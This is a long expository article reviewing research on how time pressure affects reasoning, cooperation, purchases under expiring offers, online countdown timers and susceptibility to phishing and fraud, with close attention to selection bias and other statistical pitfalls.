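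Hurry made people more credulous. Hurried participants were also more likely than people who answered once at their own pace to reject true headlines that were unwelcome to their party. Rushing people could therefore backfire for a persuader whose message is accurate but unwelcome.

### Does thinking help people rationalize?

Some psychologists expect that having time to think does harm. Dan Kahan and others argue that people use reasoning to protect the beliefs of their political group, so better reasoners are better at defending those beliefs. People who are good with numbers are more politically divided than others over climate change and gun control. In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, whether information suited participants' politics also made more difference to those who were highly numerate. If people think mostly to justify what they already want to believe, denying them time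 might even make them more accurate.

This evidence is limited because numerate people differ from others in many ways besides how much they deliberate. Bago and colleagues instead varied deliberation itself. Their participants favoured headlines that suited their own side, but by about the same amount before and after thinking. The estimated change in partisan bias was 0.004 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.17), compared with an improvement in discernment of 0.36. The interval excludes a change in bias even half as large as that improvement.

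This is a good reply for headlines, but judging a headline takes only moments. Someone who wants an expensive boiler, or has argued for a policy for years, can spend days collecting reasons for it. The participants also came from an online work platform, and few of them believed the false headlines to begin with. The reply also doesn't explain why extra time led people to give more belief-based answers in one of the logic experiments. Deliberation seems to help people catch false factual claims, but it is much less certain that it helps someone with a conclusion to defend.

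### Cooperation and the people who missed the deadline

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that hurrying people makes them more generous. In their game, four strangers each received $4 and chose how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. If everyone contributed everything, each person would leave with $8. But if one person kept the $4 and the other three gave everything, that person would leave with $10 and the others with $6. One group had to decide within ten seconds, and the other had to wait at least ten seconds before deciding. The hurried group contributed 15.31 percentage points more of their money. Rand and colleagues concluded that many people cooperate by default and that deliberation makes them more selfish.

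Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. In the hurried group, 65.9% missed the deadline, while 7.5% of those told to wait failed to do so. With everyone included, the hurried group gave 0.37 points less than the other group (confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). When they dropped everyone who had broken the time rule, as the original researchers had done, the hurried group gave 10.37 points more.

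Dropping people who answer late can create such a difference even if hurry has no effect. Suppose that each condition contains 100 people. By temperament, 40 decide quickly and give 70% of their money, while 60 decide slowly and give 50%. The average contribution is 58% in both conditions. A researcher who drops the late answers removes the 60 slow people from the hurried condition, which raises its average to 70%. In the other condition, everyone waits as instructed, so the average stays at 58%, 12 points lower.

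In the results from the University of Copenhagen, excluding participants who missed the deadline or didn't wait reversed the result. With everyone included, the hurried participants contributed 53.5% and the others 61.0%. The 42 of 107 hurried participants who met the deadline contributed 73.3%, compared with 60.0% for those in the other condition who had waited.

This error is a form of *selection bias*. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but dropping people for what they did afterwards can make the groups different again. The usual remedy is an *intent-to-treat* analysis, which compares everyone according to the condition they were assigned to. It avoids the bias but dilutes any real effect, because it counts people who took their time as if they had hurried.

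Rand makes this objection in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* (2017). Since only 34.1% of the hurried group complied, he calculates that the replication's results are consistent with a true effect of up to 5.45 points. He also blames the on-screen timers, which he had suggested himself. Participants who ran out of time saw the timer stop at zero but could still change their choice. They may have become confused or annoyed, or started to deliberate, and given less as a result.

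Rand also looked for signs of selection bias. Adjusting for participants' measured characteristics, such as trust and experience with similar games, did not shrink the difference among those who obeyed the time rule. But people who decide quickly may differ in ways that nobody measured. And if hurry itself raised giving by about ten points among the third who complied, it must have lowered giving by about six points among everyone else, because the overall result was near zero. Annoyance at a timer could conceivably do that, but selection bias is the simpler explanation.

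Rand's own earlier meta-analysis of 51 cooperation studies also provides only weak evidence that deadlines make people more cooperative. Time pressure increased cooperation only when the analysis excluded people who had broken the time rule. Other ways of encouraging intuition increased cooperation even with everyone included, so the case that intuition makes people cooperative doesn't depend on deadlines.

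The headline experiment is less open to this problem, because participants missed the deadline on only 4.1% of trials. Bago and colleagues had planned to drop trials on which people misremembered the dots. They kept those trials because people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking remembered the dots slightly better, so dropping them would have left a more reflective sample.

The two-response method also gives some protection, because it compares each person's first answer with the same person's second. Dropping a trial removes both answers, so it cannot create a difference between two groups of people. The remaining trials may still be unrepresentative. Bago and De Neys discarded the 12% of trials on which people missed the three-second deadline, and slow people may have had worse intuitions. But even if all the first answers on those trials had been wrong, the share of correct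 first answers to the group problems would have fallen only from about 30% to 26%.

### How much time is enough?

Most deadline experiments compare a few seconds with unlimited time, so they cannot show where extra time stops helping. *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (Yeo, Perrault and colleagues, 2024) tested time limits of one, two, three, four and five minutes on a mock-up of an online platform for public debate. The study asked 100 people to write at least 30 words on the four-day working week. The "Submit" button stayed hidden until the last ten seconds, and the page submitted the comment automatically when time ran out. Nobody could finish early or miss the deadline, which avoids the problem that spoiled the cooperation studies.

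Two coders then counted the separate arguments in each comment and the range of perspectives it covered:

| Minutes allowed | Words | Arguments | Perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 47.2 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 71.0 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 73.8 | 3.39 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 3.35 | 3.25 |

Most of the improvement came in the first three minutes. Yeo and colleagues call four minutes optimal and suggest that more time can do harm, but with about 20 people in each group, the drop at five minutes is far too small to support this. Participants' opinions fit the idea somewhat better, since 61% thought four minutes was just right and 60% found five minutes at least a little long. The counts show at most a plateau after about three minutes, close to the average of 3.07 minutes that people took when they set their own pace.

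Some of the early improvement must also come from having time to type. The limit covered reading, thinking and writing, and people with one minute wrote barely more than the required 30 words. They may have thought of arguments they had no time to write down. Counting arguments also doesn't show whether any of them were good. The plateau is specific to short comments on a familiar topic. Someone checking a boiler quotation may have to wait until the next day to reach a plumber, so a few more minutes with the salesman won't help.

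In a second experiment with 72 people, Yeo and colleagues compared four ways of encouraging people to take longer. The comments did not differ measurably in quality, but a countdown that held people on the page for three and a half minutes made them feel more hurried than the other methods did (2.78 out of 5, compared with 1.28 to 1.72). Participants preferred a message that appeared after they had written their comment and suggested pausing to review it before posting. They rated it 4.61 out of 5 for letting them reflect, while no other method scored above 3.83.

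## Evidence from high-pressure selling

The time limits in the reasoning experiments left people less time to think. A salesman's deadline can also stop a customer from finding out what other sellers charge, which may matter more. Economists study this effect through "exploding" offers, which lapse unless the customer accepts at the first meeting.

### Why a careful buyer might sign

*Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) recounts what two researchers saw when they joined sales organisations undercover. The vacuum-cleaner firm that Cialdini joined taught trainees to say that they had time to visit each family only once, and that company policy ruled out a later sale. The sociologist John Bone found a home-improvement company that gave a "first call discount" to customers who signed immediately. He also describes a kitchen company that asked undecided customers for a £50 deposit to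 hold the price.

To see why this works, suppose the £3,200 boiler is worth £3,700 to Ruth, so buying it would leave her £500 better off. Another firm's offer is equally likely to leave her £900 or £100 better off. Finding out which would take time and effort that she values at £50.

If the salesman's offer stays open, Ruth should look elsewhere. Half the time she will find the deal worth £900, and half the time she will come back for the salesman's deal, worth £500. That averages £700, or £650 after the cost of looking. If the offer ends when the salesman leaves, she can't come back, so looking will bring her either £900 or £100. That averages £500, or £450 after the cost of looking, which is less than the £500 she gets by signing now, so she signs.

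Ruth reasons correctly in both cases, but the expiry costs her £150 on average. Half the time, she ends up with a deal £400 worse than the one she would have found.

Armstrong and Zhou state the rule for any buyer. Let *x* be her gain from the current offer, *v* her gain from the alternative, which she learns only by looking, and *s* the cost of looking. E is the average over all the values of *v* she might find.

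- If the offer expires, she should buy at once when *x* ≥ E[*v*] − *s*.
- If the offer stays open, she should buy at once only when *x* ≥ E[max(*v*, *x*)] − *s*.

The second condition is harder to meet because a buyer who can return can choose the better of the two deals. With an open offer, Ruth would sign on the spot only if the boiler left her at least £800 better off, so the salesman would have to cut his price by £300. With an expiring offer, £450 is enough, so he could raise the price by almost £50 and she would still sign.

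This calculation doesn't depend on how quickly Ruth decides. The salesman could let her think at the kitchen table all afternoon, as long as she didn't contact another firm. An expiring offer can keep her from checking with other firms and still leave her plenty of time to think.

Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019), in *Take it or leave it*, point out that a buyer can have too little time to think, or no chance to compare alternatives, without facing both pressures at once. Someone buying a house may have days to consider an offer that will still lapse before the next suitable house comes up. A doorstep seller with a new product may hurry a customer who already knows what all the alternatives cost. So when more people accept an offer because it is about to expire, this doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly.

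### When expiry pays the seller

Expiring offers don't always help the seller, because some of the customers who leave would have come back. Armstrong and Zhou illustrate this with an example in which customers value a product at anything from 0 to 1. In pounds, with a top value of £1,000, looking elsewhere costs about £56, and the firm does best to charge £278 to customers who buy at the first meeting. The firm can treat returning customers in three ways:

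| Customers who come back later | Sales made at the first meeting | Firm's profit | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the same price | 20% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Pay £121 more | about 70% | 13% higher | 2% lower |
| Cannot buy | 100% | unchanged | about 6% lower |

Under the middle policy, customers who decide today pay £278, the same price the firm would otherwise have charged everyone, and those who come back pay 43% more. The policy therefore imposes a surcharge for looking around, though a salesman would present it as a discount for deciding today.

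Refusing to serve returning customers leaves profit unchanged here because the firm gains as many immediate sales as it loses later. In general, refusing raises profit if high valuations are more common than low ones and can reduce it if they are rarer. Charging returning customers more raises profit under a wider range of conditions. Either policy requires the seller to recognise returning customers. A doorstep salesman can do this, and a website with tracking software may be able to, but a supermarket can't.

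Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Armstrong and Zhou's model of two rival sellers, each has a reason to discourage customers from shopping around. When both do so, buyers pay more for less suitable products, and the sellers usually earn less than if neither had done so.

### Whether to believe the deadline

Ruth's calculation assumes that the offer really will expire. But the salesman would presumably still want to sell her a boiler if she rang the next day, so his threat is hard to believe.

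A customer who calls a seller back might have reason to worry about the price, because he can infer that she found nothing better elsewhere and charge her more. Armstrong and Zhou show that this can discourage customers from returning even if the seller never mentions a deadline. Suppose customers value the time it takes to come back at £20. Anyone who comes back must expect to gain at least £20 from the purchase, so the seller can add up to £20 to the expected price without losing the sale. Customers who foresee this will expect the higher price, but the seller can then raise it again for the same reason, so the only stable outcome is that nobody returns.

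In a preliminary draft, *Commitment and Cheap Talk in Search Deterrence*, Pan and Zhao (2019) tested whether empty threats work by having people play buyers and sellers in a laboratory. Some sellers had to keep to what they announced about later sales, some could announce anything and then change their minds, and others could not announce anything. In the version with expiring offers, most sellers who could change their minds said the offer would expire but later left it open. Their claims still affected whether buyers looked elsewhere, though less than binding ones did. Pan and Zhao explain this by assuming that some buyers believe whatever the seller announces.

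Someone who believes a false deadline can still reason correctly from it. If Ruth believes the boiler's price will change when it won't, she loses the same £150 as she would with a real deadline.

### Experiments with expiring offers

In 2009 the UK's Office of Fair Trading commissioned the economists Steffen Huck and Brian Wallace to test how different ways of presenting prices affect shoppers. University College London's *Applied research leading to the regulation of drip pricing* describes the experiment. In it, 166 people shopped for units of a product at two shops, and each visit cost them something. Everyone shopped with plainly stated prices and with two of five other presentations. The five included a time-limited offer.

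All five made buyers worse off. Drip pricing, in which the seller reveals the full price in stages, did the most harm. It reduced buyers' surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to them and what it costs, by 25%. Time-limited offers and "baiting" with a few cheap items came next. According to the research, as quoted by Out-Law News, buyers made the most errors with drip pricing and time-limited offers.

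As Sugden and colleagues explain, buyers in the time-limited version had to accept or reject the first shop's offer during their first visit. They accepted more often than a rational buyer indifferent to risk would have. But many seemed not to realise that if they came back, the shop would draw a new price, which might be lower. Their mistake was partly about the rules of the experiment, but real shoppers may well make a similar one, since few people who turn down a "today only" price expect a better one tomorrow.

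Other experiments found that people resist expiring offers. In one by Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang (2018), summarised by Sugden and colleagues, human buyers accepted the first firm's expiring offer less often than a computer program that followed the best strategy. People who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to reject an offer they should have accepted. Brown and colleagues suggest that people's intuitive response to such an offer is to reject it. In an experiment by Lau, Bearden and Tsetlin (2011), people who could punish whoever had made them an offer tended to punish those who had set deadlines.

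Sugden and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effects of an offer expiring from those of having little time to think. They gave 209 people, mostly students in England, 30 shopping tasks each. In each task, a participant had 10 points to spend on an imaginary product and kept any points left over. A computer turned over six cards one at a time, each showing a price. Most prices stayed available until the end, but in half of the tasks, one of the first three expired after either 4 or 12 seconds, when the next card appeared.

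In one of these tasks, the participant has already seen prices of 2.27 and 4.09, and the third card offers 1.75 for only a few seconds. Three cards remain, each equally likely to show any price from 0 to 10. If she rejects the offer and waits, she will pay 1.61 on average, because she can still buy at 2.27 if no lower price appears. Rejecting the offer is riskier but saves her an average of 0.14 points. That is worth about 6p, so the stakes were tiny.

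Because offers varied in quality, the researchers estimated how often people accepted an expiring price that was exactly as good, on average, as waiting. They also gave each person matching lotteries with no deadline, each a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with nearly the same average payoff as waiting in the card task.

| Time to decide | First experiment (209 people) | Second experiment (136 people) |
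|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | – | 31.6% |
| 4 seconds | 55.1% | 52.3% |
| 8 seconds | – | 55.3% |
| 12 seconds | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| 18 seconds | – | 61.1% |
| Matching lottery, no deadline | 57.7% | 58.9% |

People with less time accepted less often, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One possible reason was boredom. In the first experiment, all the cards in a 12-second task appeared at 12-second intervals, so accepting early spared people a longer wait than in the shorter tasks. The second experiment removed most of this difference by showing the ordinary cards at 4-second intervals in every task, but people with less time still accepted less often (p = 0.008, excluding the 2-second tasks).

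The 2-second result mostly shows people running out of time, because the computer counted a failure to answer as a rejection. Sugden and colleagues think people rarely ran out of time at 4 seconds. Some hesitant people may still have been too slow, since about 37% of those who accepted in the 12-second tasks took more than 4 seconds. The effect of a time limit depends partly on what happens when it runs out. If a failure to answer had counted as acceptance, the shortest limit might have produced the most sales.

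The 4-second limit did not make people noticeably worse at telling good offers from bad ones. At both speeds, they chose a price when a lower one was available in only 1.7% of tasks, and their choices followed the value of the offers about equally closely. Sugden and colleagues suggest that extra seconds gave people time to dwell on the uncertainty of waiting, which made the definite price more appealing. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't account for the lower figure at 18 seconds.

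These results need not contradict the persuasion experiments, in which hurry made weak arguments more persuasive. The participants here saw a number and knew the odds, so they had no weak argument to be persuaded by.

### Hurrying people whose offers stay open

In *Time Pressure and Regret in Sequential Search*, Klimm, Kocher and colleagues (2022) hurried people but let no offer expire, so participants could return to any price they had seen. The 192 participants in Munich each bought an imaginary product worth 50 points in ten successive tasks. Prices ranged from 1 to 100 points, and seeing another price cost 2 to 4 points, depending on the task.

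One group lost a point for every 4 seconds spent on a decision, and the other lost a point for every 60 seconds. There was no deadline, so no one could be excluded from the analysis for missing one, as many people were in the cooperation studies.

Over all ten tasks, hurry did not change how many prices people looked at. Both groups averaged about 3.8 per task, when 4.56 would have been best. The hurried group stopped at the right point less often (53% of tasks, compared with 62%), but they sometimes stopped too soon and sometimes too late.

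In the first task, by contrast, hurried participants looked at about 0.5 fewer prices on average and earned 13.33 points before charges for slowness, compared with 23.14 for the unhurried group. Klimm and colleagues calculate that if the unhurried group had faced the same charges, it would still have earned 16.63 points, compared with 11.75 for the hurried group. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that people would have lost nothing by ignoring the clock.

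Experience therefore seems to protect people, and Ibanez and colleagues (2009) found the same in an earlier experiment. The first task is the relevant one for Ruth because she has little practice at buying boilers. Her old one lasted eighteen years, while the salesman sells them every week. The evidence for a first-task effect is weaker than the evidence for no effect overall, because it comes from only one purchase per participant.

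### Does a deadline make an offer more attractive?

According to Cialdini's scarcity principle, making an offer seem rare makes it look more valuable, as Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Troubling Online Shopping Habits* says in describing online "urgency" tactics. In the search model, a deadline doesn't change how much Ruth values the boiler; it only means she gives up more by leaving. A salesman who sells more boilers with a deadline can't tell whether it made the boilers seem more valuable or made customers give up more by leaving.

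The matching lotteries provide a partial test. If expiry adds appeal, people should choose an expiring price more often than an equally good sure amount that doesn't expire. Sugden and colleagues made six such comparisons across their two experiments, not counting the 2-second tasks. People chose the expiring price significantly more often in two of them, both with 12 seconds to decide, and the other four showed no significant difference. The buyers who avoided expiring offers are also evidence against a general rule that deadlines attract people.

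Sugden and colleagues also tested whether people accept expiring offers to avoid regret, since someone who buys at once never finds out what she missed. In one version of the experiment, the computer turned over the remaining cards after every purchase, which should have made expiring offers less tempting. People accepted them slightly more often in that version, though the difference could be due to chance.

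But these experiments are a weak test of the scarcity principle. Each card stated its price and participants were buying only points, so they had no reason to treat scarcity as a sign of quality. The principle may hold for products that are harder to value, such as hotel rooms or boilers, because shoppers might take a deadline as a sign that other people want them. A fair test would vary only the deadline, keep what people lose by leaving the same, and ask them what they think the product is worth.

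### Countdown timers in online shops

Citizens Advice's *Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* reports a much larger and more realistic experiment. More than 8,000 adults shopped for broadband, gym memberships and hotel rooms on imitation websites, with a chance to win a prize for each best-value choice. One group saw "was/now" prices that compared the current price with a higher one. A second group also saw eye-catching design, and a third saw both plus a "time-bound element". A control group saw none of these.

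The "was/now" prices alone made people less likely to choose the best deal or visit a competitor's site. Adding the other two practices usually made choices worse still, but the effect varied between markets. Citizens Advice's summary describes these additions together, so it does not show how much harm the time-bound element did. The time-bound category was also broad, covering both countdowns such as "20 seconds left on this offer" and discounts such as "first 3 months free", which set no deadline for deciding.

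Such designs may not simply rush people. There was some evidence that the full combination made people with poor mental health or money worries spend longer choosing a broadband plan, relative to other shoppers. More time on a page is therefore not a reliable sign of better deliberation, since people may spend some of it working out a confusing offer.

Few experiments isolate the effect of the timer itself. In *The time is ticking*, a master's thesis on timers that reach zero without ending the deal, Tiemessen notes that researchers have mostly classified and counted such designs, and that only a handful of studies have looked at their effects.

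The search model also fits an online timer less well than a doorstep visit. Sugden and colleagues point out that an expiring offer deters people from looking elsewhere only if they have little chance to do so before it ends. Someone with ten minutes left to accept a hotel deal can open another site and compare prices. The timer may still deter them by making the comparison feel too risky or too much trouble, but then its effect depends on the shopper's reaction as well as the terms of the offer.

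Other studies count how often shoppers encounter timers, usually as part of wider surveys of *dark patterns*. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, define these as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into certain actions.

In the best-known survey, *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Mathur and colleagues (2019) used an automated program to examine more than 11,000 shopping sites. The program found almost 2,000 dark patterns, which they sorted into seven categories, so it detected dark patterns on fewer than a fifth of the sites. Countdown timers and limited-time offers belong to only one category, so the program must have detected time pressure on even fewer sites.

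The program could find only text on a page, as Princeton Alumni Weekly explains, so it would have missed a deadline shown only in an image. The number of sites also doesn't show how many people see these designs, since one large shop may have more visitors than a thousand small ones.

A more recent review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority suggests the problem persists. Enactor, a software vendor, reports that by November 2025 the regulator had reviewed more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors and found possible breaches of consumer law in 14 of them. Its concerns included misleading time-limited offers and countdown timers that kept resetting. The figures also cover other practices, so they don't show what share of businesses used false timers.

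An auditor can check whether a timer is false by returning after it reaches zero, but shoppers may have learned to ignore timers on sites that reset them every day. A shop would have to show the timer to some visitors and hide it from others at random to measure how much it changes what people buy.

Doorstep and telephone selling are harder to audit than websites. Armstrong and Zhou note that salespeople often offer inducements for a quick decision in casual, private conversations, which leave little evidence. Customers in these settings are also least able to compare prices before the offer ends.

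## Evidence from fraud and social engineering

A fraudster has even more to gain from rushing people than a salesman does, because one phone call to the bank he claims to work for would often expose him. A boiler salesman can still make the sale after a customer asks for a second quotation, since his boiler is real and may still be the best deal.

Some frauds aim at money directly. Others are *social engineering*, in which an attacker gets into a computer system by deceiving the people who use it. The most common tool for both is *phishing*, which means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted sender in order to obtain passwords or payments.

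### A fraud from first contact to payment

In many impostor frauds, the story creates the deadline, so the fraudster doesn't need to tell the victim to hurry. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* describes victims who moved their money to "protect" it, and who often lost as much as they had available. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* (Lyu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) describes a version from China in which the fraudster tells victims that the police are about to arrest them, perhaps for money laundering, and that they can prove their innocence by transferring their money to a "safe account".

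The presenters of the BBC television series *The Real Hustle* re-created hundreds of real scams on unsuspecting members of the public, filming them with hidden cameras from the first meeting to the payment. Afterwards they explained the scam, returned the money and asked for permission to broadcast. One presenter, the magician Paul Wilson, analysed the scams with the computer scientist Frank Stajano. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) describes one in which the target was a barman.

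A woman who seemed rich befriended the barman and let him overhear that her new diamond ring, which had cost £5, was worth £3,500. After leaving, she rang the pub in distress to say that she had lost it. Her accomplice, posing as a customer, pretended to have found the ring and wanted a reward. She told the barman over the phone that she would pay £200. He told the accomplice that the reward was £20, haggled, and gave him £50 from the till, expecting to keep the difference, but she never rang back.

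The customer could walk out with the ring at any moment, so the barman was under time pressure even though no one in this story states a deadline. The woman was on the phone when he first spoke to the customer, so two people were waiting for his answer. Nobody forbade him to ask for advice, but his own lie kept him from doing so, because he could hardly consult a colleague about a profit he was making dishonestly with the pub's money.

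In other episodes, the scammers discouraged victims from seeking outside help more openly. In one, tourists bought a bundle of fake banknotes, and an accomplice posing as a fellow victim warned them that a gang might retaliate if they went to the police. In another, Wilson pretended to be a policeman and told a man who had just paid for a car to stay in his seat or face arrest. Wilson then drove off in the car, and the man stayed seated for more than twenty minutes. He had plenty of time to think, so hurry doesn't explain why he stayed. Stajano and Wilson attribute it to the sudden change of circumstances, his respect for authority and his wish to get out of trouble.

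### The time principle

Stajano and Wilson drew seven principles from these scams about how victims behave. According to the *time principle*, people who must make an important choice under time pressure switch to a different way of deciding, and fraudsters steer them towards one that involves less reasoning.

They almost left out time pressure. Their early drafts had six principles, because they weren't sure whether it belonged with victims' weaknesses or was just a technique scammers use, like sleight of hand in a card game. They decided to include it after reading research on decision-making. The economist Herbert Simon had argued that people usually settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Melissa Finucane and colleagues had found that time pressure can shift decisions from reasoning towards feeling.

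Stajano and Wilson (2011) acknowledge, in a shorter version of their paper for a computing journal, that the material began as a television show, not a controlled experiment. The ring fraud, for example, was never tried on a barman without time pressure for comparison. The scams therefore only illustrate the principle, and the scientific support for it comes from laboratory research of the kind described in earlier sections.

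Television also changed the evidence in two ways. First, the presenters had to compress time for filming, so they staged a fraud with a fake lottery ticket in a single encounter. Criminals usually spread this fraud over several days or weeks, adding proof at each meeting. In such long frauds, the victim may have weeks to think before a hurried demand at the end. Second, one woman, who worked with the police to help victims of fraud, refused to give her details to a fake recruitment agency, and the producer cut her from the programme despite Wilson's protests.

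### Spotting fraud against the clock

Controlled experiments have tested whether a time limit makes people worse at recognising fraud. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) showed 224 students and staff 36 emails, half phishing and half genuine. Participants rated each one from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate", and the most accurate could win cash prizes. One group had five minutes in total, or about eight seconds per email. The other worked at its own pace and took around 10 to 15 minutes.

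The researchers measured discernment with a statistic called *d′* ("d-prime"), which compares how often someone flags phishing emails with how often they wrongly flag genuine ones. Each rate is first converted into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve:

d′ = z(share of phishing emails flagged) − z(share of genuine emails flagged)

Someone who guessed at random would score 0, and someone who flagged 69% of the phishing emails and 31% of the genuine ones would score about 1.

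The hurried group averaged 1.00 and the other group 1.19. For a person who makes both kinds of mistake equally often, that difference means roughly one extra mistake in 36 emails. Jones and colleagues call the effect relatively small and add that a tighter time limit might have changed it. Hurry mattered less than the general difficulty of the task, since average accuracy was only 68% and nobody classified every email correctly.

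These participants knew some of the emails were fraudulent and were looking for them. People who open an email about a parcel at work usually aren't looking for fraud, so they may well be less accurate. Time pressure could affect them more, if they need spare time to become suspicious at all, or less, if they wouldn't have checked the email anyway.

Lyu and colleagues found a bigger difference. They asked 170 people in China to judge 16 online situations, half of them fraudulent. Some situations offered a gain, while others threatened a loss. Discernment was 2.49 without a time limit and 1.70 with one. These scores appear to be sums of the d′ for gains and the d′ for losses, so halving them, to about 1.25 and 0.85, makes them comparable with those of Jones and colleagues.

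The time limit was generous. For each question, the researchers rounded up the unhurried group's average time, so an average of 36 seconds became a limit of 40. Many people would have finished within the limit anyway, yet the hurried group reported considerably more time pressure (24.29 on the researchers' scale, compared with 18.25 for the unhurried group). The instructions had also warned the hurried group that missing answers could affect their payment. Worry about the time limit or payment may have done more harm than any actual shortage of time.

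The time limit reduced discernment for threatened losses but had no significant effect for offers of gain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people can quickly recognize and reject an offer that seems too good to be true. A threat lacks that obvious warning sign, and fear might also make people react before they have looked closely. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and with only four frauds of each kind, the difference could come from the particular stories.

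The result warrants caution. The paper describes its rating scale in contradictory ways, with 4 meaning "credible" in the instructions but "fake" in the scoring. It also doesn't explain how the researchers scored questions that participants didn't answer in time. If they counted these as failures to spot a fraud, the time limit would have lowered the hurried group's score even if it hadn't affected anyone's judgement.

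Distraction seems to have a similar effect. *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025) reports research by Milena Head's team at McMaster University in which people became significantly worse at spotting suspicious messages when other tasks placed heavy demands on their attention, though not necessarily on their time.

### Emails that claim a deadline

The sender of a phishing email can claim there is a deadline but normally can't limit how long the reader takes. The experiments above did not test claimed deadlines, but Raywood-Burke, Jones and Morgan (2023) did in *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*. They asked 271 people in the UK to imagine being Christie, an employee of a technology company, and to decide, with no time limit, whether she would respond to each of 30 emails.

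The emails covered five subjects. For each subject, the researchers wrote one version without any persuasion technique and others that called for a quick reply, came from someone in authority, or did both. Further versions, left out of this table of response rates, appealed to scarcity:

| Subject of the email | No technique | Urgency | Authority | Authority and urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference invitation | 24.4% | 38.0% | 69.7% | 46.1% |
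| Invoice | 83.0% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 85.6% |
| Losing access to an account or files | 36.9% | 41.0% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| Losing pay or leave | 51.3% | 77.5% | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Survey | 46.9% | 25.1% | 69.0% | 40.5% |

Urgency alone raised responses by 26 points when Christie stood to lose pay or leave. It made no significant difference to responses to the invoice, which most people would have answered anyway, or to the warning about lost access. It nearly halved responses to the survey, perhaps because an urgent survey seems suspicious or annoying.

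Adding urgency to an authoritative email made no significant difference to responses for three of the five subjects and sharply reduced them for the other two. On average across all five, urgency raised the response rate of plain emails by about 5 percentage points and lowered that of authoritative ones by about 9.

The deadline in the conference invitation seems to have put people off. The response rate was 24.4% for the plain version, 69.7% for the version that used authority alone, and 46.1% for the version that combined authority with urgency. Without the authority-only version, an investigator might have credited the deadline with some of the increase from 24.4% to 46.1%.

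Raywood-Burke and colleagues used only one email for each combination, so some of these differences may come from the wording. They also measured how many people would respond, not how well people told honest deadlines from false ones. This measure has the same weakness as counting signatures on boiler contracts, since a payroll department might really need a correction by Friday. The choices also don't show whether the deadline made anyone think for less time.

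Earlier research had made urgency look more dependable. Raywood-Burke and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Emma Williams, Joanne Hinds and Adam Joinson (2018), as evidence that authority, urgency and scarcity are among the more successful phishing techniques, and another in which urgency was more effective than authority. They suspect results vary because researchers seldom controlled for what the emails were about.

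The evidence on how people read urgent messages is also mixed. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, a 2023 review, cites research in which people concentrated on the urgent parts of phishing emails and tended to overlook the source, grammar and spelling. It also cites work in which the need for a quick decision did not affect how people processed the emails.

Phishing emails collected from real inboxes are unlikely to isolate the effect of time pressure, because criminals combine it with other techniques. An email saying that a bank will close someone's account unless she confirms her password immediately combines the bank's authority, the threat of a loss and a deadline. Lyu and colleagues cite an analysis that found fear-inducing tactics in more than 60% of phishing emails. If the urgent emails are also the frightening ones, a researcher who counts clicks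 can't tell whether people responded to the urgency or the fear.

### Reported losses and AI-assisted fraud

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. Impostor scams have been the most reported type since 2020. The FTC received more than a million reports of them in 2025, with losses of over $3.5 billion. Investment scams cost people more than twice as much, over $7.9 billion.

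The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Criminals used AI to clone voices, create false social media profiles and forge identity documents. The AI-related losses were about 4% of the almost $21 billion total reported in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

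The FBI acknowledged that both AI figures could be too low, iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The count covers only complaints that mentioned AI, and someone who mistook a cloned voice for her grandson's may never learn that software produced it.

None of these totals measures the effect of time pressure. About 70% of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, which may resemble the long frauds that Stajano and Wilson describe more than a hurried phone call. A cloned voice can make a call urgent, but it also changes who seems to be calling. If a woman sends money at once because she hears a voice like her grandson's begging for help, her trust in the voice and her fear for him may matter more than the short time she had.

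### Why victims' accounts cannot establish the cause

Many victims may truthfully report that a fraudster rushed them, but this doesn't show that rushing worked. Suppose that fraudsters make 1,000 calls and hurry the listener in 800 of them. Hurry has no effect, and 5% of people pay in either case:

| | Calls | People who paid | People who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 800 | 40 | 760 |
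| Unhurried | 200 | 10 | 190 |

An investigator who interviews the 50 victims will find that 80% of them were hurried. She may conclude that hurrying people makes them more likely to fall for fraud, but the 80% only reflects how often fraudsters hurry their targets. To see that hurrying made no difference, she would also need to know how many of the 950 people who resisted were hurried.

Official statistics include some of those people. Agostino (2026) points out in *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* that most of the impostor scams reported to the FTC involved no financial loss. But people who report a failed scam are unlikely to be typical of everyone who resisted one. Someone who hangs up after five seconds has little to report and may never find out whether the caller would have rushed her.

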